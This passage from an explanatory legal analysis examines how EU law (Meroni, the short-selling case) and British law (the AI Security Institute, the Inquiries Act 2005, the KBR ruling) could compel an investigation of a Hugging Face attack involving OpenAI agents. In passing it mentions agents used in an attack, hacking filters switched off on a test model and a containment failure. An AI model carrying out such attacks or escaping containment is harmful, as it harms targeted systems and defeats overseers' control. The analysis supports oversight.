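The Commission's simplest argument is that the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol used a public model, so OpenAI could not easily call this testing before release. OpenAI might argue that switching off the hacking filters made the test version a different product, but the Act regulates the model as well as the system around it. The Commission could start with GPT-5.6 Sol and then ask about the research model, because both were involved in the same attack. If OpenAI challenged a fine, the Court of Justice would make the final decision, and it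 has not yet ruled on the exemption.

### The Meroni doctrine

EU law has no close equivalent of the Appointments Clause. The Commission can appoint an expert without a vote in the European Parliament. The courts are more concerned with how much discretion an EU institution delegates to an outside body.

The leading case arose from a levy that the High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, charged steelmakers in the 1950s to even out the price of scrap metal. The High Authority left much of the work, including calculating what each company owed, to private bodies in Brussels. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged a demand for payment.

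In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), the Court of Justice annulled the demand. It held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers if it supervises their use and courts can review the results. It may not delegate broad discretion to make policy, because that would shift responsibility away from the institution the treaty gave it to. An outside body also cannot receive greater powers than the institution has. The Brussels bodies had not been bound by duties that applied to the High Authority, such as giving reasons for decisions.

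The Court relaxed this doctrine in 2014. An EU regulation let the European Securities and Markets Authority ban short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less) in an emergency. The United Kingdom, then a member of the EU, argued that the agency had received too much discretion. The Court disagreed in *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* because the regulation set precise conditions for a ban and courts could review any ban. It also noted that the agency was a public body created by EU legislators, whereas the bodies in *Meroni* were private.

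An expert can probably lawfully test OpenAI's model for the Commission, as long as the Commission makes the binding decisions. The EU could probably also create an AI safety agency with its own power to demand access, if the law set clear limits. Letting a private group such as METR decide whether a model could stay on the market would be much riskier legally.

American limits on private regulators lead to a similar division of work, in which private experts advise and public officials decide. The main difference is in the rules for public investigators. In the United States, the 2014 agency's leaders would have to be appointed as the Appointments Clause requires, and the president could probably dismiss them. The EU treaties require commissioners to act independently and forbid them to take instructions from any government. Commissioners can still face political pressure, but no national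 leader can fire one as President Trump fired the FTC's two Democrats.

### The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

The British government has had its own frontier model testers since 2023. They work at the AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and examine models by agreement with the developers. The institute has no statutory power to demand a model, its logs or an interview.

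Agreements have often worked well for the British institute. In May 2026, while the Commission was still negotiating with Anthropic, The Decoder reported that the institute had tested Mythos directly. But after an incident it would be in much the same position as METR, because the developer could decide what to show it. The institute would also be a poor choice to investigate every incident, since it disclosed a serious containment failure of its own in 2026.

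### A statutory inquiry

A British minister who wanted compulsory powers could set up an inquiry under the Inquiries Act 2005 without asking Parliament for a new law. The Act covers events that have caused, or could cause, public concern, and the Hugging Face attack would probably qualify.

The minister also chooses who chairs the inquiry, and the chair does not have to be a judge. Alexis Jay, a professor of social work, chaired the statutory inquiry into child sexual abuse in England and Wales. The minister must consider whether the panel as a whole has the necessary expertise, and generally cannot appoint anyone with a direct interest in the matter or a close link to an interested party. An AI researcher could therefore lead an inquiry into a developer, but recent work for that developer might disqualify them. The panel can also have expert advisers, known as assessors.

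The chair can order people to testify, provide written statements and hand over documents. Under the Act, the chair can also order them to produce "any other thing" they control for the panel to inspect, examine or test. This wording is broader than most American subpoena laws, and a chair could cite it to demand a copy of a model, although nobody seems to have tried. Ignoring an order without a reasonable excuse is a crime, and the chair can ask the High Court to enforce it.

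In 2023 the British government tried to withhold some of former prime minister Boris Johnson's messages from the Covid-19 inquiry, saying they were irrelevant. The High Court ruled that the inquiry's chair could demand the material and judge its relevance.

An inquiry cannot decide whether anyone is guilty of a crime or liable for damages, though its findings may suggest that someone is. The minister sets its terms of reference and can restrict what it publishes or end it early, but can dismiss the chair only on limited grounds, such as misconduct or a conflict of interest. British inquiries often take years, so an AI inquiry would need to secure the logs first.

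### British powers over an American company

The biggest obstacle is obtaining evidence held abroad. In *R (KBR, Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021), British investigators handed an American company's representative a demand for documents during a meeting in London. The company had British subsidiaries but had never itself done business in the UK. The UK Supreme Court held that the investigators could not use the demand to obtain documents the company held abroad, because Parliament had not clearly given them the power to do so.

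The case concerned a different statute, but OpenAI could make the same argument against an inquiry that ordered its San Francisco headquarters to produce the agents' logs. The inquiry could more easily demand what OpenAI's British subsidiary holds or controls, or question employees in London. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would be much easier to investigate.

The British government said in July 2024 that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful AI models. Ministers later spoke of making developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and giving the institute more independence from government, but they delayed the bill. Parliament had not passed such a law by early December 2026.
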